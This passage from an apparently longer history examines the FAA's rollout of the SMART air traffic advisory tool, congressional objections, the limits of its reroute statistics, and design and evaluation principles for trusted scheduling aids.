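*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. The staffing data could prevent some refusals, because the tool might no longer recommend sending traffic through a short-staffed sector.

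Staff may find it useful to have SMART gather the data, whatever they think of its recommendations. The U.S. Department of Transportation's contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), describes staff having to search numerous screens and spreadsheets for information held in separate systems. A planner might open SMART every morning for the weather and traffic picture but ignore its advice. Login counts would not show that the advice was being ignored.

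The contract went to Air Space Intelligence, a company whose software airlines already use to plan flights. Ryan gives its value as $875 million over 12 years. That price also covers a replacement for the decades-old system that the Command Center uses to balance traffic with capacity. The department describes SMART as an enhancement within this larger system.

*FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) explains that FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the Command Center in Virginia. The Command Center passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on them. Controllers remain responsible for separation. In principle, this arrangement stays well short of Bekier's tipping point because people still make the decision.

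The specialists' review also changes what local managers can learn about the software. Suppose SMART makes 100 recommendations, of which 70 are good. If the specialists pass on 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, the facilities receive 63 good and 9 bad, so about 88% are good. Local managers would be right to trust these recommendations more than unreviewed ones. But their experience would be a poor basis for judging a later version that sent its recommendations straight to them. The checks may also be weaker than they appear if each group assumes that another has already checked carefully.

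Controllers may not know when SMART has affected a flight's route. A controller sees only that the flight has come through her sector instead of the one next door. If the extra aircraft adds to her workload, a record of the time the flight saved will not include that added work.

### From three airports to the whole country

SMART went from contract to daily use in three months. The department announced the contract on June 22. That month an FAA adviser said a first demonstration could take place in September, according to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*. On September 21, the FAA began using the tool for flights at the three main Washington-area airports, Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. Traffic managers who followed the news could have expected a launch around then, but they would still have had to learn how to use the software.

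In June, the head of the airlines' trade association, Airlines for America, had called the project an encouraging step and said that airlines were coordinating closely with the FAA. But three days before the launch, Politico reported that airlines could not get answers to basic questions, including whether they could opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool panicked* (2026). Airlines can support a tool and still object to how it is introduced. Their opinion matters because the FAA wants them to use SMART's shared picture to agree on routes and departure times.

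On the day the tool launched, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia called for the FAA to suspend it (Beyer, 2026, *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA*). By October 2, a conversation with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). A week later he helped lead a letter asking for a pause, so the conversation evidently had not satisfied him.

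Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) was another of the more than two dozen lawmakers who signed the letter, dated October 9. They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation and knew of no effort to train staff. Several sources had told them that frontline workers learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all. The lawmakers asked whether the FAA had:

- made a formal decision to put SMART into service, completed a safety risk assessment, and skipped or shortened any steps to meet the launch date;
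- tested the tool in severe weather, with degraded data and during an outage;
- consulted the controllers' union, the airports and the airlines, and trained the people who would use it;
- given staff a way to override a recommendation, even after local managers had accepted it;
- recorded each recommendation and whether people accepted or overrode it.

They also asked whether the department had classified SMART as "high-impact" AI, a category that includes AI in traffic control systems under a White House budget office memorandum. If so, the department would have to test the tool before using it, assess its impact with an independent review, and train operators sufficiently, unless it waived a requirement in writing.

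These are mostly questions and do not prove that the FAA missed any of these steps. The claim about short notice comes from unnamed people cited in the letter. The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, says it had no part in the tool's design, testing or implementation. This is better evidence about consultation because the union knows whether it took part, although individual controllers could have helped without the union's involvement. The union does not seem to object to the idea of the tool. Its president, Nick Daniels, has described SMART as a way to plan ahead while people still separate the aircraft.

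The government's reply has mostly been about who is in charge. *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and said controllers would always control the airspace. His department said that the software makes scheduling recommendations for experts to consider and does not actively manage aircraft in flight. That is a fair answer to people who fear that software will direct aircraft, and it may justify less testing than a tool that instructs pilots would need. But it doesn't answer the questions about training and testing, and a local manager who doesn't recognise a poor recommendation can't protect a sector from it.

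In their letter, the lawmakers also treat SMART partly as a tool for controllers and warn of automation bias among overworked staff. If recommendations go only to managers, controllers cannot simply obey the software, but managers and specialists can still accept its advice too readily.

In mid-October, Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how the FAA had assessed the tool's risks, according to *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026). On November 10, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to airspace managed by all 22 en-route centres. Pope and Ryan note that the announcement did not address the questions about testing and training.

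### Did the FAA cut the evaluation short?

The FAA extended the tool 50 days after launching it. The October letter describes a 90-day evaluation before nationwide deployment, which would have lasted until about December 20. By that account, the FAA extended the tool 40 days before the evaluation was due to end. But *Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause* (2026), Representative Ocasio-Cortez's press release about the same letter, describes "plans to expand nationwide in the following 90 days", which would mean the FAA was on schedule.

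The FAA could also keep collecting data in Washington to evaluate the tool while other centres began to use it. It matters more whether the FAA had set a standard for expansion in advance and whether the tool had met it. The lawmakers had asked for this information, including which metrics would count as success and who would judge them. Staff at the other centres have the same interest in it, because most presumably had no experience of SMART and needed some reason to think it would work for them.

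Another 40 days would have fixed only part of the problem. The first 50 days ran from late September to early November, after most of the summer thunderstorms and before most of the winter snow. Even the full 90 days would have missed most of the summer storms, when planners most need help with rerouting. Washington is also only one region, and the passive Final Approach Spacing Tool succeeded in Dallas but not in Southern California.

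Twenty-four House Democrats wrote to the FAA again on November 24. They said they had still not received "any substantive information" showing that the FAA had validated SMART before extending it, Ryan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*. They asked what data the FAA had used and how it would keep traffic moving if the software failed, and they requested a reply by November 30. The FAA may have evaluated SMART thoroughly and kept the results private, but private results give outsiders no reason to trust the tool, and they help planners only if managers share them.

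The second letter also mentions unproven reports of possible retaliation against FAA employees who questioned the pace of deployment. If staff believe these reports, the FAA could lose one of its best sources of information about the tool. Planners who fear for their jobs may ignore a bad recommendation without reporting it. The FAA would then receive few complaints and might conclude that people were satisfied, even though the fault remained.

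The router malfunction and nationwide ground stop came on November 13, three days after the extension. The FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause, noting that it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. This limits how a software fault could spread, although a recommendation still changes the traffic once a manager accepts it. The timing was unlucky because most staff knew the tool only by reputation, and somebody who heard about both events on the same shift might connect them. In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Ranking Members Larsen, Carson Statement on Last Night's Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), the committee's senior Democrats said they expected answers from Bedford at a hearing in early December. Their statement was about the outage and modernisation spending and did not name SMART.

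### What 180 reroutes show

The FAA's main evidence is that SMART helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each, or 30 hours and a little over 14,000 gallons in total. These are real benefits if the estimates are right. The reroutes also suggest that managers found at least some of the recommendations worth following.

The figures do not show whether people relied on the tool correctly. To show that, the FAA would also have to publish how many recommendations SMART made, how many of them people rejected, and how many turned out to be wrong. The table gives three invented records that would all produce 180 reroutes.

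| How planners responded | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations accepted | Reroutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose well | 170 of 200 | 10 of 40 | 180 |
| Accepted too much | 140 of 150 | 40 of 50 | 180 |
| Refused too much | 180 of 600 | 0 of 100 | 180 |

The average saving could be 10 minutes in every row. In the first row, good reroutes might save 11 minutes each and bad ones lose 7. In the second, good ones might save 14 and bad ones lose 4. In the third, every reroute might save exactly 10. The FAA would have a different problem in each case. The second group needs to check recommendations more carefully, while the third is missing 420 chances to save time.

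People can also refuse a recommendation at any of three stages. If the specialists, the Command Center and the local managers each passed on 80% of what they received, only about half the recommendations would result in a reroute, so 180 reroutes would require about 350 recommendations. The reasons for refusal may also differ by stage. Specialists might reject a recommendation because the data are wrong, while a local manager might reject one because he has no spare controller. A single acceptance rate would hide these differences, so the lawmakers' question about logging matters as much for improving the tool as for accountability.

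The average saving also probably overstates what the rejected recommendations would have saved, because planners presumably accept the ones that look most useful. The saving is an estimate, since nobody can observe how long a rerouted flight would have taken on its original route. Planners might also have rerouted some of the 180 flights without SMART, and moving a flight to a new route can slow down or speed up others. The true benefit could still be larger than the FAA reports if the reroutes relieved crowded sectors and reduced delays for other flights.

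The small number of reroutes also limits how much anyone could have learned about the tool. The FAA averaged fewer than four a day across three airports. If 20 local managers had shared them equally, each would have handled nine in seven weeks. A manager could form an opinion of the tool from nine cases but would need far more to learn when its advice is poor, especially without hearing how the flights turned out.

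### Introductions that took longer

Alaska Airlines has more experience with software from the same supplier. Its dispatchers, who plan flights and follow their progress, were sceptical at first. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), Bret Peyton of the airline says it "took a while" to convince them that the tool was a decision aid that would not "run rogue", although he describes the change itself as relatively quick. This is a manager's recollection, without measurements of use, but it suggests that truthfully telling people that software is only advisory may not be enough to win their trust at first.

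Dispatchers also have a simpler reason than FAA planners to accept a good reroute, because they work for the airline that saves the fuel. An FAA manager has to consider several airlines, and a reroute may send extra aircraft into a colleague's sector. Success at one airline is therefore weak evidence that managers at 22 centres will accept the same supplier's advice.

In San Francisco, planners could use the ground delay tool's advice only after a summer of tests. The tests did not convince everyone, but the project produced a record of the tool's use as well as an estimate of savings.

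NASA and the FAA spent far longer on a surface tool at Charlotte Douglas airport in North Carolina. Together with American Airlines, they used it in daily operations for about four years, starting in September 2017. The tool recommended how long to hold departing aircraft at their gates so that they would not queue on the taxiways with their engines running. Tower staff and the airline's ramp controllers, who direct aircraft near the gates, used the tool while developers were still revising it in response to these users' experience. In 2021, the FAA estimated that shorter taxi times at Charlotte were saving more than 275,000 gallons of fuel a year.

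That estimate, like the one for SMART, measures the tool's benefit, not how much people relied on it. But the Charlotte tool gave each held flight a time to leave its gate, so researchers could compare the advised time with the actual one. This comparison needs care, since an aircraft may leave four minutes late because the ramp controller disagreed with the tool or because a passenger was slow to sit down. Researchers also had four years to see whether people's behaviour changed as they became familiar with the tool, and to test it in every season.

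Charlotte was also an easier place to win support. American operates most of the flights there, so when one of its aircraft waits at the gate to shorten the queue, the airline usually gets those minutes back on another flight. Its ramp controllers can see the shorter queue from their tower. A manager who accepts a SMART reroute may help an airline at an airport hundreds of miles away, and won't know whether the reroute worked unless somebody tells him.

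## Design principles and the evidence behind them

A manager who never hears how a reroute turned out learns little about when to refuse the next one, and the designers learn nothing about their software. Several organisations have published advice on building tools that people can learn to judge. Most of the advice is sensible, but much of it rests on weaker evidence than its wording suggests.

### Where the advice comes from

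EUROCONTROL's SHAPE project, which produced the SATI questionnaire, also issued 22 principles for building trust. Kelly (2003), in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems: Principles*, based them on simulations, earlier research, and visits in late 2000 to control centres in Rome, Malmö and Stockholm. Kelly acknowledges that the principles come more from practical experience than from academic study.

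Several of these design principles come from the Rome centre, which involved 20% of its controllers in developing a new system, then spent eight months on training and transition. Controllers first used the system live at night, when traffic was light. The centre kept some of the old equipment as a backup but never went back to it. This introduction went well, but nobody compared it with a quicker one. Two decades later, controllers in Rome were making little use of their arrival manager, so a centre that introduces one system well can still have trouble with another.

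The FAA gives more specific advice in its *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook* (Zingale and Woroch, 2019), which draws on published research, the FAA's rerouting experiments with novices, and interviews with six people who had attended workshops on new flow tools. Zingale and Woroch say that research on such tools in air traffic is not extensive and that their guidelines are the best available. In places they go further than the evidence. For example, they call hands-on training highly effective, although the FAA's own comparison, published the same year, found no significant advantage over slides.

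British guidance has a similar basis. *ATM automation* draws on a review of research, accidents and regulations, and its findings were presented to conferences and a workshop of senior managers. That process can identify impractical advice, but it can't show whether following the advice changes what controllers do.

### Rules of thumb that need a closer look

Two of the guidelines give numbers, which makes them easier to test. Kelly suggests that controllers will accept a conflict alert with a false alarm rate of "a few per cent" if it never misses a real conflict, but doesn't say what the percentage refers to. In the earlier example, the tool gave false alerts for 5% of harmless pairs, but 72% of its alerts were false. A tool could therefore meet the guideline on one reading and miss it by a wide margin on the other. American controllers also worked with alerts of which nearly half were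 false, with no measurable loss of response to the true ones.

Zingale and Woroch advise designers to show a recommendation if it is at least 70% reliable. Whether 70% is enough depends on the harm a mistake does. If refusing a good advisory does 1 unit of harm and following a bad one does k, a person who can't tell them apart should follow the tool only when its reliability is above

k / (1 + k)

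The threshold is 70% when following a bad advisory is about 2.3 times as harmful as refusing a good one. In the earlier example about blame, following a bad advisory did relatively more harm, and the thresholds were 80% for the traffic and about 95% for the controller. A less reliable tool can still help somebody who is good at spotting its mistakes. The 70% figure comes mainly from research on alerts, including a study of drone control. In the air traffic experiment that the handbook cites, the weaker aid succeeded 80% of the time. Nobody has established a threshold for landing orders.

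### What European regulation may require

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is turning advice of this kind into rules for systems that use AI. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says that Level 1 systems support a person's decision, Level 2 systems make decisions or act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems work with little or no human intervention. This scale is separate from the National Research Council's ten levels. An arrival manager that only recommends a landing order would be at Level 1. One that acted unless the controller objected would be at Level 2, and controllers would probably resist it more.

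EASA's first proposed rules, published in November 2025, set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will fit the general standards into the rules for each area of aviation. EASA planned to issue it in 2026, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), but had not done so as of September. EASA lists regulations on air traffic services, ground equipment and controller licensing among those affected.

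The first proposal responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The EU delayed some of the Act's requirements in 2026, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. European air traffic services therefore know what EASA is likely to ask about, but they don't yet know what a scheduling tool must do to comply or by when.

For now, the most detailed guidance is in EASA's concept papers. The 2024 issue has chapters on explanations, human-AI teaming, errors and failures. It also applies its guidelines to two air traffic tools, one that predicts climb and descent rates and one for time-based separation. EASA says the guidance is not yet definitive. It covers only machine learning, so it would not apply to a tool that finds a landing order by searching through the possible orders.

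That may change. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* counts search and optimisation methods as AI and lists flow management as a use of AI. EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue of the concept paper, which adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and Level 3. Covering conventional schedulers would make sense from a human factors perspective, because a controller has the same trouble judging a landing order whichever method produced it.

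EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the person's role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions, and how the organisation will detect misuse or worsening performance after the system enters service. An air traffic service could answer both questions with evidence from simulations and logs.

### Seven principles a service could test

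Most advice relevant to scheduling fits into seven principles. The last column gives the best evidence for each, including results from earlier chapters of this history.

| Principle | What a designer would build | Best support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Show limits and confidence | A sign that conditions are unsuitable, and the change that would make the advice wrong | Experiment with novices, field use in San Francisco |
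| Keep plans stable | A freeze horizon, and a minimum saving before the tool changes an order | Simulation and field use, but no direct test of how much stability is best |
| Make edits and trials cheap | A private "what if" mode that recalculates at once | Small simulation, requests from users |
| Fit the time available | A short advisory that expires when it is too late to follow | Simulations, controllers' comments |
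| Include users' real objectives | Costs for overtaking, work in other sectors and lost spare time | Field test in Dallas without a comparison, expert judgement |
| Train on failures | Simulator sessions with wrong data and with the tool switched off | Experiment on knowing a tool's weak conditions, expert judgement on practising failures |
| Log overrides and learn from them | A record of each advisory, the response and the reason | Expert judgement, one field case using flight records |

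A simple way to show confidence in a forecast is to display how accurate recent forecasts have been. The storm forecast behind New York's departure tool calculates such scores for its predictions 30, 60 and 120 minutes ahead. Zingale and Woroch report that some traffic managers display them to decide how much to trust the forecast. This shows that planners find the scores useful, but not that the scores improve their decisions. A score based on the past hour may also be misleading just as the weather changes.

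Zingale and Woroch cite two FAA flow tools that allow trials through a "Model Mode", in which traffic managers can see what a measure would do before they put it into effect. A yellow background, a blue border and a time stamp distinguish the model from the real situation. The Phoenix coordinator, whose changes made slot markers jump on other people's screens, wanted a similar way to preview changes. The Atlanta simulation supports immediate recalculation more directly, although it had only two runs with each reduced set of tools.

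Designers can use the SESAR checklist on flexibility to find missing objectives, but they still have to decide how much weight to give each one. Kelly recommends involving a representative sample of users, because the people available for a project are often not the people whose work it will change. A team of only approach controllers might give no weight to extra work in the en-route sectors.

Both sets of guidelines recommend that training include practice in recovering from failures as well as in normal operation. Kelly adds that services should test whether controllers have understood a tool and should not use training to make up for a poor design. However, research has found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, so a service should measure whether practice helps its own staff catch errors.

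The evidence for logging overrides is mostly indirect. The developers of New York's departure tool used flight records, not an override log, to correct its storm ratings. An override log could reveal similar faults, but only if people give honest reasons for their overrides. Staff will soon learn to give the reason that causes the least trouble if a manager uses the log to discipline them.

### When the principles conflict

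A stable plan is sometimes worse than the best available one. With the one-place limit, the tool's order of H1, H2, M1, M2 has 45 seconds less total delay than the next-best order, M1, H1, H2, M2. H2 can be 15 seconds late without affecting any other aircraft. Each further second also holds up M1 and M2, adding three seconds to the total delay, so the two orders have equal total delay when H2 is 30 seconds late.

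Suppose the error in H2's estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, and the other aircraft are on time. A tool that always displays the best order then has about a 16% chance of changing this one. If it changes an order only to save at least 60 seconds, H2 has to be at least 50 seconds late, and the chance falls to about 5%. The rule sometimes keeps an order that is up to 60 seconds worse than the best, but it adds only about 3 seconds on average, which seems worthwhile for two-thirds fewer changes. A complete freeze can add far more, since a two-minute delay to H2 makes the tool's order 165 seconds worse than the order of arrival. Somebody must therefore be able to change a frozen order for a good reason.

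Reading explanations takes time that controllers need for managing traffic. TAPAS, a SESAR project, tested AI tools for flow management and conflict resolution in real-time simulations with expert controllers. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the project concluded that trust mattered more to operators than explanations, which is consistent with the mixed results of other explanation experiments. Zingale and Woroch recommend showing the factors behind a recommendation only on request. A designer could also display a brief reason only when the tool departs from the order of arrival. If that happens for 6 of 40 aircraft an hour and each message takes 5 seconds to read, a controller spends 30 seconds an hour reading them. However, controllers may take the absence of a message to mean that all is well, when the tool may lack information about a problem.

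A tool that matches the user's habits may never improve on them. The FAA design standard reprinted in the handbook says that decision aids should be consistent with users' strategies and expectations, which would favour landing aircraft in order of arrival. One compromise is for the tool to choose the familiar order when it is within, say, 30 seconds of the best. For the four aircraft, arrival order is 150 seconds worse, so the tool would still recommend a change. In close cases, controllers would get the plan they expected and lose at most 30 seconds. Nobody has tested whether this would make them more willing to accept the unfamiliar plans.

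The hardest conflict is between making advisories easy to accept and getting controllers to check them carefully. In the earlier example, accepting an advisory took 17 seconds, including 8 for checking. Highlighting the recommended order and adding a one-press "accept" button saves entry time but also makes the check easier to skip. Acceptance would rise whether controllers were saving entry time or skipping the check.

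Under EASA's approach to AI-based tools used by aviation organisations, a tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it should be qualified if people rely on the output without such a check. The same reasoning can be applied to an arrival manager. Checking 40 advisories an hour at 8 seconds each would take more than five minutes. A service that relies on controllers to catch errors should show that they have that time at busy periods. If they don't, the service needs stronger evidence that the software is right.

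### Redesigning the four-aircraft advisory

Suppose the existing tool minimises total delay, moves each aircraft by at most one place and recalculates with every radar update. It shows "H1, H2, M1, M2" and the landing times on a separate screen. The heavy aircraft arrive on one route and the medium ones on another. (The new settings below are illustrations.)

The designers start with the objective, using past refusals and interviews to set a penalty of 30 seconds for overtaking an aircraft from another direction and 200 seconds for overtaking one on the same route. The recommended order now totals 420 + 30 = 450, compared with 570 for the order of arrival, so the tool still puts H2 ahead of M1. If all four aircraft were on the same route, the recommended order would total 420 + 200 = 620, and the tool would keep the order of arrival. With these penalties, Controller C, who mostly refused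 swaps between aircraft on the same route, would see few of the advisories she used to reject.

Next, they add the 60-second rule and a freeze horizon 20 minutes before landing. The arrival sequencer can accept or reject the swap until then. If she does nothing, the arrival order stays the same, and the tool does not suggest the swap again.

The designers freeze the landing order 20 minutes before landing because M1 has to lose 195 seconds. Flying 10% slower for 20 minutes absorbs 133 seconds, leaving 62 for a longer path. If the sector has room for a path that adds at most 90 seconds, controllers must start delaying M1 about 16 minutes before landing, so they have about four minutes to learn of the decision and act on it. If the sector had less room, or coordination between sectors were slower, the designers would have to freeze the order earlier.

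The sequencer's timeline then shows a short message: "H2 before M1. Saves 150 seconds. Check if H2 is over 55 seconds late." The limit was 65 seconds when the comparison covered only delay, and the penalty for overtaking reduces it to 55. The sequencer can compare this limit with the radar or a pilot's report. The proposal doesn't appear in the controllers' aircraft labels, where it might look like a decision. Once the sequencer accepts it, M1's label shows how much time the aircraft must lose.

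If she doubts the advice, she can drag M1 ahead of H2 in a trial mode. The tool shows the order of arrival, which has 570 seconds of delay, and the best order that keeps M1 ahead of H2, which has 465. It also shows which sectors would have to act. Nothing moves on anyone else's screen until she confirms a choice. She can still confirm one after the freeze if H2 runs late. To reject the swap, she presses "H2 late", "no room", "other sector" or "other". The software saves her reason with the data it had at the time, so an analyst can later check whether H2 was late.

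If the wind data stop arriving, the screen shows this prominently and marks the order as out of date. Before the sequencer uses the tool live, she practises handling a wrong wind forecast, a pilot's report that nobody has entered, and a complete failure that leaves her to finish the sequence by hand.

### What to measure before and after

The service should collect the same data for the old and new versions and decide beforehand which results would make it stop or revise the change.

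| Measure | Sign of improvement | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to an order already shown | Fewer changes, with similar delay | Fewer changes, but much more delay |
| Good and bad advisories accepted | Higher d′ | More acceptance, but lower d′ |
| Deliberate errors caught in a simulator | More caught | Fewer caught, even if people like the tool more |
| Workload in each position | Lower or unchanged for everyone | Lower for the sequencer, higher for en-route controllers |
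| Delay and losses of separation in similar traffic | Less delay, no more losses | Less delay, more losses |
| Sequencing by hand in a simulator | Skill holds steady | Skill declines over the months |

The panel that decides which advisories were good should include en-route and approach controllers, and its members should not know how the sequencer responded. A trust questionnaire can accompany these measures, but a higher score would count as an improvement only if people also became better at telling good advice from bad. The test of manual skill may become a regulatory matter in Europe because, according to Waller, EASA's ethics assessment covers the risk of de-skilling.

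Researchers should introduce deliberate errors only in the simulator. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 60% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 80 errors with each version of the tool. Twenty sequencers could each face four errors with the old version and four with the new one. The errors would have to be rare among sound advisories, or the sequencers would check far more carefully than they do at work.

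A live comparison is harder because all the controllers directing aircraft to a runway share one landing order, so the service can't give the new tool to only half of them. Instead, the service could introduce the redesign at one airport while a similar airport keeps the old version, then switch the second airport some months later. If each airport improved only after its own switch, better weather or lighter traffic would be a less likely explanation.

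The service would still not know which of the changes had helped. Simulator trials can separate the effects of some changes, for example by comparing the display with and without the message about H2. Engineers can test the 60-second rule even earlier by replaying recorded traffic and counting how often each version would have changed the order. The replay would need no controllers and would show whether the 3-second delay calculated for four aircraft holds for a full evening of arrivals.
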